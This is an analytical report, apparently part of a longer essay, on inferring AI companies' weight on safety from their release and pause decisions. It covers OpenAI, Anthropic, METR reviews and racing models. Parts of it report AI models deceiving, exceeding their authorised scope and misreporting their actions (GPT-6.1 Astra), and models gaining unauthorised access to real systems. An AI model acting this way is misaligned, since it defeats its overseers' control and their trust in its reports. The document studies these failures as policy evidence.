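OpenAI released the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave as reasons that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested staying within its authorised scope and reporting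 the actions it had taken.

This is much better evidence of what OpenAI believed than the August pause was. In August OpenAI acted on something it could not rule out, but here it named tests that the model had failed. OpenAI thought the new model was worse than an earlier one in two specific respects, so an observer can reject the possibility that it held the model back with no particular fault in mind.

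The tests don't establish how much harm OpenAI expected. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity researcher Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information did not indicate how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that OpenAI had not publicly defined terms such as staying in scope. Suppose that shelving the model cost OpenAI $600 million, and that the feared harm was again a $20 billion disaster. Failing the two tests is compatible with OpenAI thinking the release would make the disaster one percentage point more likely, or ten. If it thought one, it gave up $600 million to avoid $200 million of expected harm, so λ is at least 3. If it thought ten, λ need only be 0.3.

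The cost is also hard to estimate, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI lost only the extra sales that the new version would have brought. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in doing tasks without human help. Exceeding instructions does the most damage in that kind of work, so the features that made the model valuable may also have made its faults more serious.

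Shelving a model gives only a lower limit on λ. The release of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier gives something like an upper limit, since OpenAI judged that model safe enough to sell. Together, the two decisions place OpenAI's standard somewhere between the two models' test results. Researchers with the full results could compare later releases with that standard, but to turn it into a safety weight they would still need to know how much harm OpenAI expected from a model with each score.

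Jain's comment that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a close decision, which is normally the most informative kind. If it was close, the expected harm multiplied by λ was only slightly more than the cost of waiting, or just over $600 million in the example above. An observer could know that figure almost exactly and still not know whether λ was 0.3 or 3. Decisive test results would have revealed more of what OpenAI believed about the risk, but they would have made the choice easy at almost any weight, so the decision would have revealed little about λ.

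### Evidence of what a company believed

Companies now publish long accounts of the risks they see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the danger from misaligned models into numbered claims. It calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely" and expected harm from known misalignment "low". It lists other harms as "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

These phrases are hard to use in a calculation. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 5%, and their estimates of λ will differ fivefold. "Low" is worse, because it also expresses a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Two companies could both expect $100 million of harm, and the one that cared less about it would be more likely to call it low. The word therefore reflects both the company's estimate of the risk and the weight it puts on safety, which the observer is trying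 to separate.

Changes in the ratings are more useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. The rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons had also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed an unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards. Anthropic presumably meant roughly the same thing by each word in both reports, so an observer can conclude that it had become more worried, but not how much more.

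METR, the organisation that tested o3, reviewed the report's misalignment section in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

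If the risk was low because Anthropic's models were not capable of much harm, a longer delay would have prevented little harm, and releasing them is compatible with a high weight on safety. But an observer shouldn't apply the same low estimate to a more capable model with the same safeguards. The review is better evidence of what Anthropic should have believed than of what it did believe. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and Anthropic's managers had those examples when they made their decisions.

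METR later found a difference between what Anthropic said in public and in private. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Both versions can be accurate, but the public one makes the company sound surer than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

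Outsiders cannot check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also found that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of that evidence. A company that uncertain may not have a single estimate of the risk, in which case the observer should use a range.

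Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also help observers infer how much weight a company gives safety, because they could see the company's evidence and wouldn't have to take its word for what that evidence implied.

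Company leaders sometimes give numbers for the risk. In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance that AI goes really badly at 25%. That figure can't be used in the stopping rule, because it covers every company's models over many years. The rule depends on how much one more week of work on one model would lower the danger, and a leader could think the total risk is very high but that the extra week would reduce it by almost nothing.

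### Beliefs that suit the company

All of this assumes that the observer should find out what the company believes and take that belief as given. Critics can object that a company which profits from releasing a model has a reason to believe it safe. Even if no one lies, managers may promote optimists, question alarming results harder than reassuring ones, or stop looking once they have an answer they like. Cotra makes a related point about who sets standards. She expects outside scientists to trade safety against speed very differently from employees, because they would also suffer from a loss of control but have much less to gain from going faster.

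In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts whether an old ship is fit to carry emigrants. Repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts and sincerely trusts the ship when it sails. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Yet an observer who judged the decision to sail by what the shipowner believed that day would find nothing wrong with the weight he gave to safety.

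An analyst can calculate the weight twice, once with the company's own risk estimate and once with the estimate an informed outsider would have reached from the same evidence. In the running example, the company's estimate gives a range of 1.67 to 3.0, and the outsider's gives 0.83 to 1.5. If the company had good reasons for its optimism, the higher range describes it better. If it talked itself into the optimism, the lower range is fairer, because managers who cared more about safety would have tried harder to get the estimate right. The direction of the company's past errors may help decide which range to use. Honest estimates should turn out too high about as often as too low, while wishful ones will mostly be too low, especially just before a launch.

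A company can also protect a convenient belief by not testing it. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of having a flaw, and releasing it with the flaw would cause $2 billion of expected harm. A $10 million test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $600 million in delay. A company whose weight on safety, λ, is below 0.3 would gain nothing from the test, because it would release the model whatever the result. Once we include the price of the test, skipping it implies that λ is below 0.35.

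A company that thinks the risk is low might also skip the test, but with a weight of 1.3 it would have to put the chance of a flaw at no more than one in 200 to think the test not worth running. Skipping a relevant test that takes little effort can therefore be better evidence of how a company weighs safety than the release that follows, particularly if the company had no earlier results that could justify such confidence.

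If a bad test result would oblige a company to pause, the pause may also hurt it far more than the expense of the test. This gives a company with strict rules a reason not to test. OpenAI's standard in August weakened that reason, because the company acted when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and skipping tests would not have ruled it out.

What a company knows depends on how thoroughly it looks, even when nobody is avoiding bad news. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. It found a fourth, from January 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Without the outside request, Anthropic might still believe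 there were only three. But a company that preferred not to know would be unlikely to respond by searching more than three thousand times as many transcripts, or to publish what it had missed.

### Soares's charge against Anthropic

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, charges that Anthropic's conduct does not match its leaders' stated beliefs. In this report's terms, anyone who believes AI could well be catastrophic should expect great harm from going fast. If people who say they believe this go fast anyway, either they don't believe it or they put very little weight on other people.

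The numbers make the charge look strong. If we value each life at $5 million, the figure used earlier for a cancer case, the death of all eight billion people would be a harm of $40 quadrillion. A company with a weight of 1 should then wait another week, at a cost of $150 million, if it expected the week to lower the probability of extinction by at least four in a billion. We might expect someone who puts the chance of things going really badly at 25% to think a week of safety work could achieve that, although "really badly" need not mean extinction.

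Not caring about other people is a poor explanation, however, because extinction would kill the company's leaders too. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and its managers care only about that value. They would still pay $150 million for a week's delay that lowered the probability of extinction by more than 1.5 in 10,000, since extinction would destroy the company. If they release the model anyway, they probably expect the delay to reduce the risk by less than that. This is one of the few cases in which a release decision limits how much the company could believe a delay would reduce risk, however little weight it gives to safety.

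When Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost. His reason was that competitors were "blazing ahead". On this view, the total danger may be very large, but Anthropic could remove almost none of it by stopping alone.

Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in his reply to Nathan Calvin's similar criticism, which Mowshowitz reprints. He said that much of what Calvin objected to followed from Anthropic's longstanding strategy, which he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standards of the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, and Amodei thinks this works far better if the company is at the frontier. If he is right, a delay that made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier could increase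 the expected harm to others, and even a company that put a very high weight on safety would release its models quickly.

The defence makes Anthropic's conduct consistent with its leaders' worldview, but it would do the same for almost any fast release, so release dates alone cannot support it. The belief behind it also suits the company. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic readily adopts measures that reduce harm without threatening its place at the frontier, as people who held this view should, and what it does when it has a comfortable lead.

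The pauses after the July incidents suggest Anthropic does not apply Kaplan's argument to every delay. It stopped some training for several weeks without waiting for its competitors to agree, because it expected to have better monitoring and stronger sandboxes by the end. Its leaders seem to think a pause is worthwhile when it gives them time to fix a known fault, but nearly worthless when it only postpones the next model. Soares's charge is strongest if they are wrong about pauses that only postpone a model and had the evidence to know it.

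## Telling preference from competitive pressure

A company may release a model early because it cares little about harm to others, or because a rival is about to launch something similar. In the running example, the company refused a seventh week of testing that would have cost it $150 million and avoided $100 million of expected harm, so its safety weight, λ, was at most 1.5. If an imminent rival launch had raised the cost of that week to $400 million, the upper limit would be 4.0. The lower limit would still be 0.83, because the company had accepted the sixth week at the old cost.

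The rival's launch may also reduce the harm that waiting avoids. If the rival's model is just as dangerous and available to the same people, holding back the company's own model prevents less harm. The table gives the upper limit on λ if waiting another week would still avoid the full $100 million of harm, and if it would avoid only half.

| Cost of the seventh week | Week avoids $100m of harm | Week avoids $50m of harm |
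|---|---|---|
| $150m (no rival launch) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| $400m (imminent rival launch) | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The calculation should use the chance of a rival launch as the company saw it at the time. If it saw a 40% chance that the rival would launch that week, the expected cost of waiting was $250 million and the upper limit is 2.5. Companies seldom know each other's schedules, so a company that is always nervous about its rivals will often rush to beat launches that don't happen.

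Waiting under competitive pressure is much more informative than releasing quickly. If the company had tested for a seventh week at a cost of $400 million, its weight on safety would have to be at least 4. A hurried release in the same week would be consistent with almost any weight an observer might have expected.

### How competition shifts effort towards speed

So far the rival's launch date has been fixed, but the rival also watches the company and chooses its own pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. Each expects arriving first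 to be enormously valuable.

If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry as a whole puts more into speed and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic, even if nobody's values change. An observer who calculated a company's safety weight before and after a new competitor entered could therefore find that the weight had fallen, although the managers cared about safety as much as before.

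Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. For example, suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth $1 trillion to a company, a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of minus $200 billion. But if a rival wins, the company expects to lose $600 billion, so it prefers to race, even though every company would be better off if none did.

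*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that companies can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies rush ahead despite an expected loss. Rushing under those conditions shows only that a company expects others to go ahead without it, not that it is indifferent to its own survival.

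In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models rivals whose unsafe activity threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless of them determines which levels are possible. If AI companies behave like this, an observer would infer the same safety weight for all of them, however much their preferences differed.

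The two models differ on whether extra competitors increase the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, and adding more makes them less reckless. An observer's correction for the number of rivals therefore has to depend on how the particular race works, including whether the competitors share a fixed pool of resources.

### When racing companies stop

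*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how far two companies that care only about profit will develop a dangerous technology before they stop. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced company's technology and disappears only when both companies have stopped. A company that stops cannot restart.

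Suppose first that each company sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology will go at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It will go no further than the point at which a company would stop if it assumed that its rival's technology would stay frozen at its current level. In one of their examples, this upper limit is

T = (1/k) · ln((b + g/2) / d)

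Here b is the rate at which development makes the market more valuable, g is how strongly a company's market share depends on being ahead, d is the initial rate of disaster, and k is how fast that rate grows. With b at 0.3, d at 0.2 and k at 0.4, two companies that always split the market equally (g = 0) stop after 1.0 units of development. If g is 1, the limit is 3.5 units, and both companies reach it in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot.

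Competition has more than tripled how far the companies go and raised the disaster rate at which they stop from 0.3 to 0.8. An observer who knew the market's value but ignored the competition for market share would conclude that the companies gave their own destruction only three-eighths of the weight they actually gave it.

However, companies don't immediately notice when a rival stops. Until the rival notices, a company that stops first loses ground and the danger continues. If detection is slow enough, both may race until a disaster occurs, though each would prefer that both stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, disasters arrive at a rate of one per unit of time and the discount rate is 10%. With a year as the unit, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if companies take more than 15 years on average to detect a stop.

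AI companies have learned of each other's pauses within weeks, so at that level of danger, the delay in learning of a rival's pause is a poor excuse for never stopping, though a better one for stopping late. Each company would prefer to stop only after it knows the other has. When news travels fast, the resulting delay is roughly of the same order as the time it takes to detect a pause.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company suspects its rival might be a type that never stops, rather than a rational one. If detection takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same, their formulas imply that both companies will certainly race to disaster if each puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, both might stop at once or both might race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two rational companies race forever has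 an upper limit, which falls as trust grows. If the rate of disaster is 0.6 instead of one, racing is certain whenever trust is below about 38%.

A company that says it can't stop because its rival won't is making a claim about the rival, and an observer can ask how much distrust it would take to justify continuing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If the two men believed each other, complete distrust can't explain why their companies kept going. They might still have worried about checking compliance, about companies whose leaders had not said the same, or about China. They may also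 have thought the danger was still too low to justify stopping.

Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies restart after a pause. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading company's technology is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, companies race, and when it is high, racing can't last. At intermediate risk, both racing and holding back are equilibria, depending on what each company expects its rival to do. Two pairs of companies with the same preferences and the same beliefs about the danger could then behave in opposite ways, and an observer would be wrong to attribute the difference to their values.

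### Two developers with the same record

Redwood Research's rushed reasonable developer and its less concerned developer can also produce identical records. The rushed reasonable developer might be hurrying because it thinks letting a competitor a year behind catch up would be disastrous. Redwood Research calls the less concerned developer's case "limited political will". In the simplest version of that case, people with leverage can extract concessions up to some total cost.

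Suppose the rushed developer has a weight of 3, and the rival launch makes a seventh week of testing cost it $400 million. It values the harm avoided that week at $300 million, so it releases after six weeks. The other developer has a weight of 0.2 and would release after four weeks if left alone. Its safety staff have enough influence to make it accept up to $300 million of delay, and they use that influence to get the fifth and sixth weeks, which avoid the most harm. Both developers test for six weeks, and both appear to choose their safety work efficiently.

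The two developers would respond differently if the pressure changed. Without the rival, the rushed developer would test for a seventh week, because that would mean giving up $150 million to avoid harm it values at $300 million. The other developer would still release after six weeks, because its staff have already used all their influence. If the staff resigned, it would release after four weeks.

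Money should also affect the two kinds of developer differently. Redwood Research argues that making a rushed reasonable developer more capable leads it to spend more on safety, if further capability brings diminishing returns. It adds that the effect is weaker than one might expect, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and conversations at parties. A developer that cares little about safety has no such reason to spend its new wealth on it, though richer staff may find it easier to threaten to leave.

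The measures a developer chooses can offer another clue. If it is trying to satisfy regulators or the public, it will prefer measures that look good to them for the resources they take, and these may not be the ones that prevent the most harm. A rushed reasonable developer should also adopt useful measures that nobody outside the company will notice. But this clue doesn't help when well-informed employees press a reluctant developer, because they will ask for the same measures the reasonable developer would have chosen.

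### What the companies' policies allow when rivals go ahead

Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to competitors in their safety policies. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's explanation that, if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

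People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for cases where rivals did not delay. The discussion also notes that the earlier text mentioned "escape clauses" and said that most of the benefit was expected to come through government policy. If Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on others, the revision mostly made an existing condition explicit.

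A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are weak, and Anthropic dropped its promise in the same month that it first had its Mythos-class models. This timing can suggest that Anthropic gives safety little weight, since a company that did so would abandon a commitment just as it was about to become hard to keep. But Anthropic then kept those models from general release for four months, which is hard to explain if it had changed the policy to release them faster. It may have wanted the freedom to decide case by case, and then decided to wait.

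OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September to classify Astra as critical. The revision could alter or remove the clause on rivals, so an observer should judge each release by the version in force on its release date.

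Both companies justify going ahead by arguing that waiting would prevent less harm, and neither relies on lost sales as a reason. A company that gives safety a high weight would accept the argument about harm if it were true, but would accept lost sales as a reason only up to a point. The argument about harm is also easier to check, because outside testers can confirm whether a rival has released a model that helps attackers just as much. If the rival's model is weaker or has safeguards that work, the company's own release adds danger and the argument doesn't justify it.

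OpenAI's conditions require it to announce any use of its clause, so an honest use would be easy to spot. For a release decision that followed such an announcement, an observer should adjust the estimate of the harm avoided. Without an announcement, the observer has no reason to assume that OpenAI was responding to a less careful rival.

### The claim that Anthropic is racing to build a lead

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, borrows the economists' term "revealed" and argues that Anthropic's whole plan, its "revealed strategy", has three stages. On this account, Anthropic first races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses to spend its lead on alignment research. Finally, it completes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, to gamble on a pivotal act, a single drastic step intended to end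 the danger from other AI projects.

Others had already described parts of this plan. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* summarises the strategy as racing to secure a lead over China and then perhaps slowing down briefly. The writer Scott Alexander defends a similar strategy, which he calls Plan C. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so he places much of his hope in companies that take the danger seriously and stay in the race. Alexander uses "SURA" to mean the alternative, stopping unilaterally and raising awareness.

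Anthropic's decisions fit the first stage of CA23's account, but they would also fit an ordinary attempt to make money. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) makes a related criticism of Plan C. It argues that accelerating to make AI safe is basically the same as the openly domineering plan to get there first, though it sounds thoughtful rather than jingoistic. An observer can tell the motives apart only when a company has a lead and must decide what to do with it.

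The second stage has not happened. The closest case is the four-month delay of Mythos, when Anthropic used up much of its lead while it built cyber safeguards. But that delayed only general release, and there is no sign that Anthropic stopped developing more capable models during it. To use its lead for alignment, a company would have to stop or slow development itself. Anthropic has not attempted anything like the third stage either. Most of the strategy is therefore a prediction about decisions Anthropic has yet to make, so "revealed" is the wrong word for it.

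In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a company leader's account of his own motives, so it can't settle the question. But he does give a reason to want the lead that doesn't involve pausing later, since he thinks a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices.

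The plan would also depend on the size of Anthropic's lead. A commenter in *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk at a reasonably competent company from about 40% to 20%. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month available for a pause. If every month of the pause helped equally, one month would lower the risk by less than two percentage points. The first month might well help more than the twelfth, but a company that raced for years to gain that month would need to show that racing added no more risk than the pause removed. The same commenter doubted that Anthropic saw itself as planning a one-year pause.

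### Conduct when the pressure eases

If observers accept competition as an explanation for every hurried release, no release can count against a company. They can avoid this by looking at decisions made when competitive pressure was weak. Suppose the company in the running example is months ahead, so a seventh week would cost it only $50 million. If it still refuses the week, λ is at most 0.5. This one refusal lowers the upper limit from the 4.0 inferred in the week of the rival's launch, provided that the company's preferences stayed the same.

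The observer must decide what counts as being ahead before looking at the decisions. One reasonable rule is that a company is ahead if its model beats every public rival on a fixed set of tests and no competitor has announced a launch within two months. The company may believe its lead is smaller than this rule suggests because it fears rivals' unreleased models. If so, the observer should ask for evidence from the time of the decision, such as a forecast of rivals' launches.

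The Mythos delay is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up part of a lead, but it doesn't establish much concern for other people. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, even a leader that cares only about profit will at some point pause and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up, because a disaster would destroy its own business. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier if companies also care about the losses to society. A leader's pause therefore shows that it takes the danger seriously, but evidence of its concern for other people has to come from the length of the pause.

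Anthropic offered another measure in November, promising to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), who quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it wholly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, a number he uses for illustration, it would add at most 84 days in total.

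The sacrifice is smaller still, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one, Anthropic would lose about three days' work by going 14 days without it. Anthropic accepted this real loss without any promise from competitors, but that puts only a weak lower limit on the weight it gives safety. The company calls the waiting period an experiment and a first small step, so its decision on whether to lengthen the period while it is ahead will be stronger evidence.

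A rival's setback can also help distinguish preference from competitive pressure. If OpenAI shelves a model, Anthropic loses less by waiting, and a company that had been hurrying only because of OpenAI should take longer over its next release. A company that cared mainly about sales would speed up to win OpenAI's customers. But a company following Plan C would also speed up, to build the lead it plans to use later. A faster release after a rival's setback is therefore evidence against the rushed reasonable developer who wants more time, but not against every developer with a high safety weight.

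OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 might have been such a test of Anthropic, but Anthropic had paused some of its own training after the July incidents. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is a cleaner test. An observer would need to know what release dates Anthropic and Google had planned before the news and whether they then changed them. Comparing only the actual dates would miss a delay from, say, October to November.

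Companies could also create a test. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its capability research but resume if the pause does not lead others to pause. Staff would move to alignment and product work during the pause, and the company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which should make it less burdensome than a pause under common rules. Stopping first would be reversible, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops first can never start again.

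Suppose a four-week pause of this kind would cost the company $600 million, and would avoid $6 billion of expected harm if its rival joined but none otherwise. A company with a weight of 1 should try the pause if it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival will follow. If a company thinks the chance is 50% and still refuses, its weight is below 0.2. If it refuses because it thinks the chance is only 2%, we can conclude only that its weight is below 5. Irving warns that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, so a refusal might also reflect how they make decisions.

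### Conduct towards rules that bind everyone

A company that hurries only because others do should welcome a rule that slows everyone. Amodei makes this argument for Anthropic in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He committed Anthropic unilaterally to admitting outside evaluators, but left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

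A company's support for common rules is weaker evidence that it values safety than it appears. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that calls for industry-wide rules need not be public-minded, since common limits also relieve companies of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the example where winning was worth minus $200 billion, even a company with a safety weight of zero would vote to ban racing. Established companies might also welcome rules that keep new competitors out.

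Opposing a workable common rule is more revealing, because the company can no longer say that it would fall behind. The details of what companies ask for therefore matter. In October 2026, Anthropic's leaked draft bill did not include Amodei's proposals for pacing. Mowshowitz reports that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said some of these ideas were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a bill amounts to asking for what is in it. He judged that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

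Cimino's explanation is plausible for a bill drafted soon after the September essay. It would be less plausible for a later bill, because Amodei's November essay listed speed limits and pacing among five principles for legislation. If Anthropic's next draft omits speed limits and pacing, or if its lobbyists work to weaken them, observers should lower their estimate of how much weight the company would give safety without competitive pressure.

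OpenAI has also been more specific about some rules than others. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorses pacing through collective action and government measures, but its concrete proposals concern cybersecurity, and it promises proposals on pacing "soon". Measurements and incident reports are a much smaller burden on a company than a limit on its largest training runs. OpenAI's response to a limit that would bind it would be better evidence of its preferences.

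The observer also has to ask which rival the company is worried about. An American law would relieve Anthropic of pressure from OpenAI but not from Chinese developers, and one of Amodei's reasons not to stop is the danger of authoritarian states building AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement, and he complains that Amodei's essay rarely mentions international coordination. A company that cites China as its reason for speed should be judged partly by how hard it works for such an agreement.

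### Pressure of a company's own making

A company partly creates the competitive pressure it faces. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which going fast is each side's best choice whatever the other does. One of its arguments is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that a company that is ahead also accelerates the field.

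An observer can include this effect in the calculation. Suppose that the company's refusal of the seventh week leads each of two rivals to drop a week of testing that would have avoided another $100 million of harm. Waiting would then have avoided $300 million of harm in total. At the original cost of $150 million, the upper limit on the company's weight falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If the rival launch had already raised the cost to $400 million, the limit falls from 4.0 to 1.33.

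The rivals might have dropped those weeks anyway, so the observer has to estimate how much the company's decision influenced them. How much one company influences its rivals is also the main disagreement behind Anthropic's revised policy. Anthropic fears that if it paused, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. If they are right, a lone pause avoids more harm than the company's own models could cause, but if Anthropic is right, it avoids less and may even do harm.

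There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. Within hours of Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. But admitting evaluators or adopting a popular practice is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a frontier model, so these examples don't establish that rivals would match a pause.

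A company can reduce competitive pressure on its own by being less secretive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* says that the longer companies can hide their internal capabilities, the bigger the lead they can build before rivals respond, and the harder it becomes for anyone to hold back. A company that keeps its strongest models secret gives rivals a reason to assume it is far ahead, and may later cite their haste as a reason for its own. It could instead publish when each large model finished training and how capable it was, without releasing the model or explaining how to build it.

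Such openness could still backfire, because a rival that learned it was behind might speed up. Fudenberg and Koh also find in *Racing to Ruin* that when news of a stop travels faster, each company can become more inclined to wait for the other to stop first. A company might therefore have an honest reason to keep some things private, though it could share them with evaluators who work inside several companies.

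In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that force the choice. By this standard, release dates alone aren't enough to judge a company that says competition forces its pace. If its managers want to go slower, they should be willing to spend money and use their influence to make that possible. If the company cites the race every year but does little to end it, it probably doesn't object to racing very much.

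## Telling safety from the other reasons for a delay

Competition can push a careful company to release models so quickly that it looks careless. A careless company can also look careful when it holds back a model, since the delay may gain its customers' trust, or the company may have lacked the computing power to sell the model anyway. A delay is therefore evidence of concern for other people only to the extent that it leaves the company worse off on balance.

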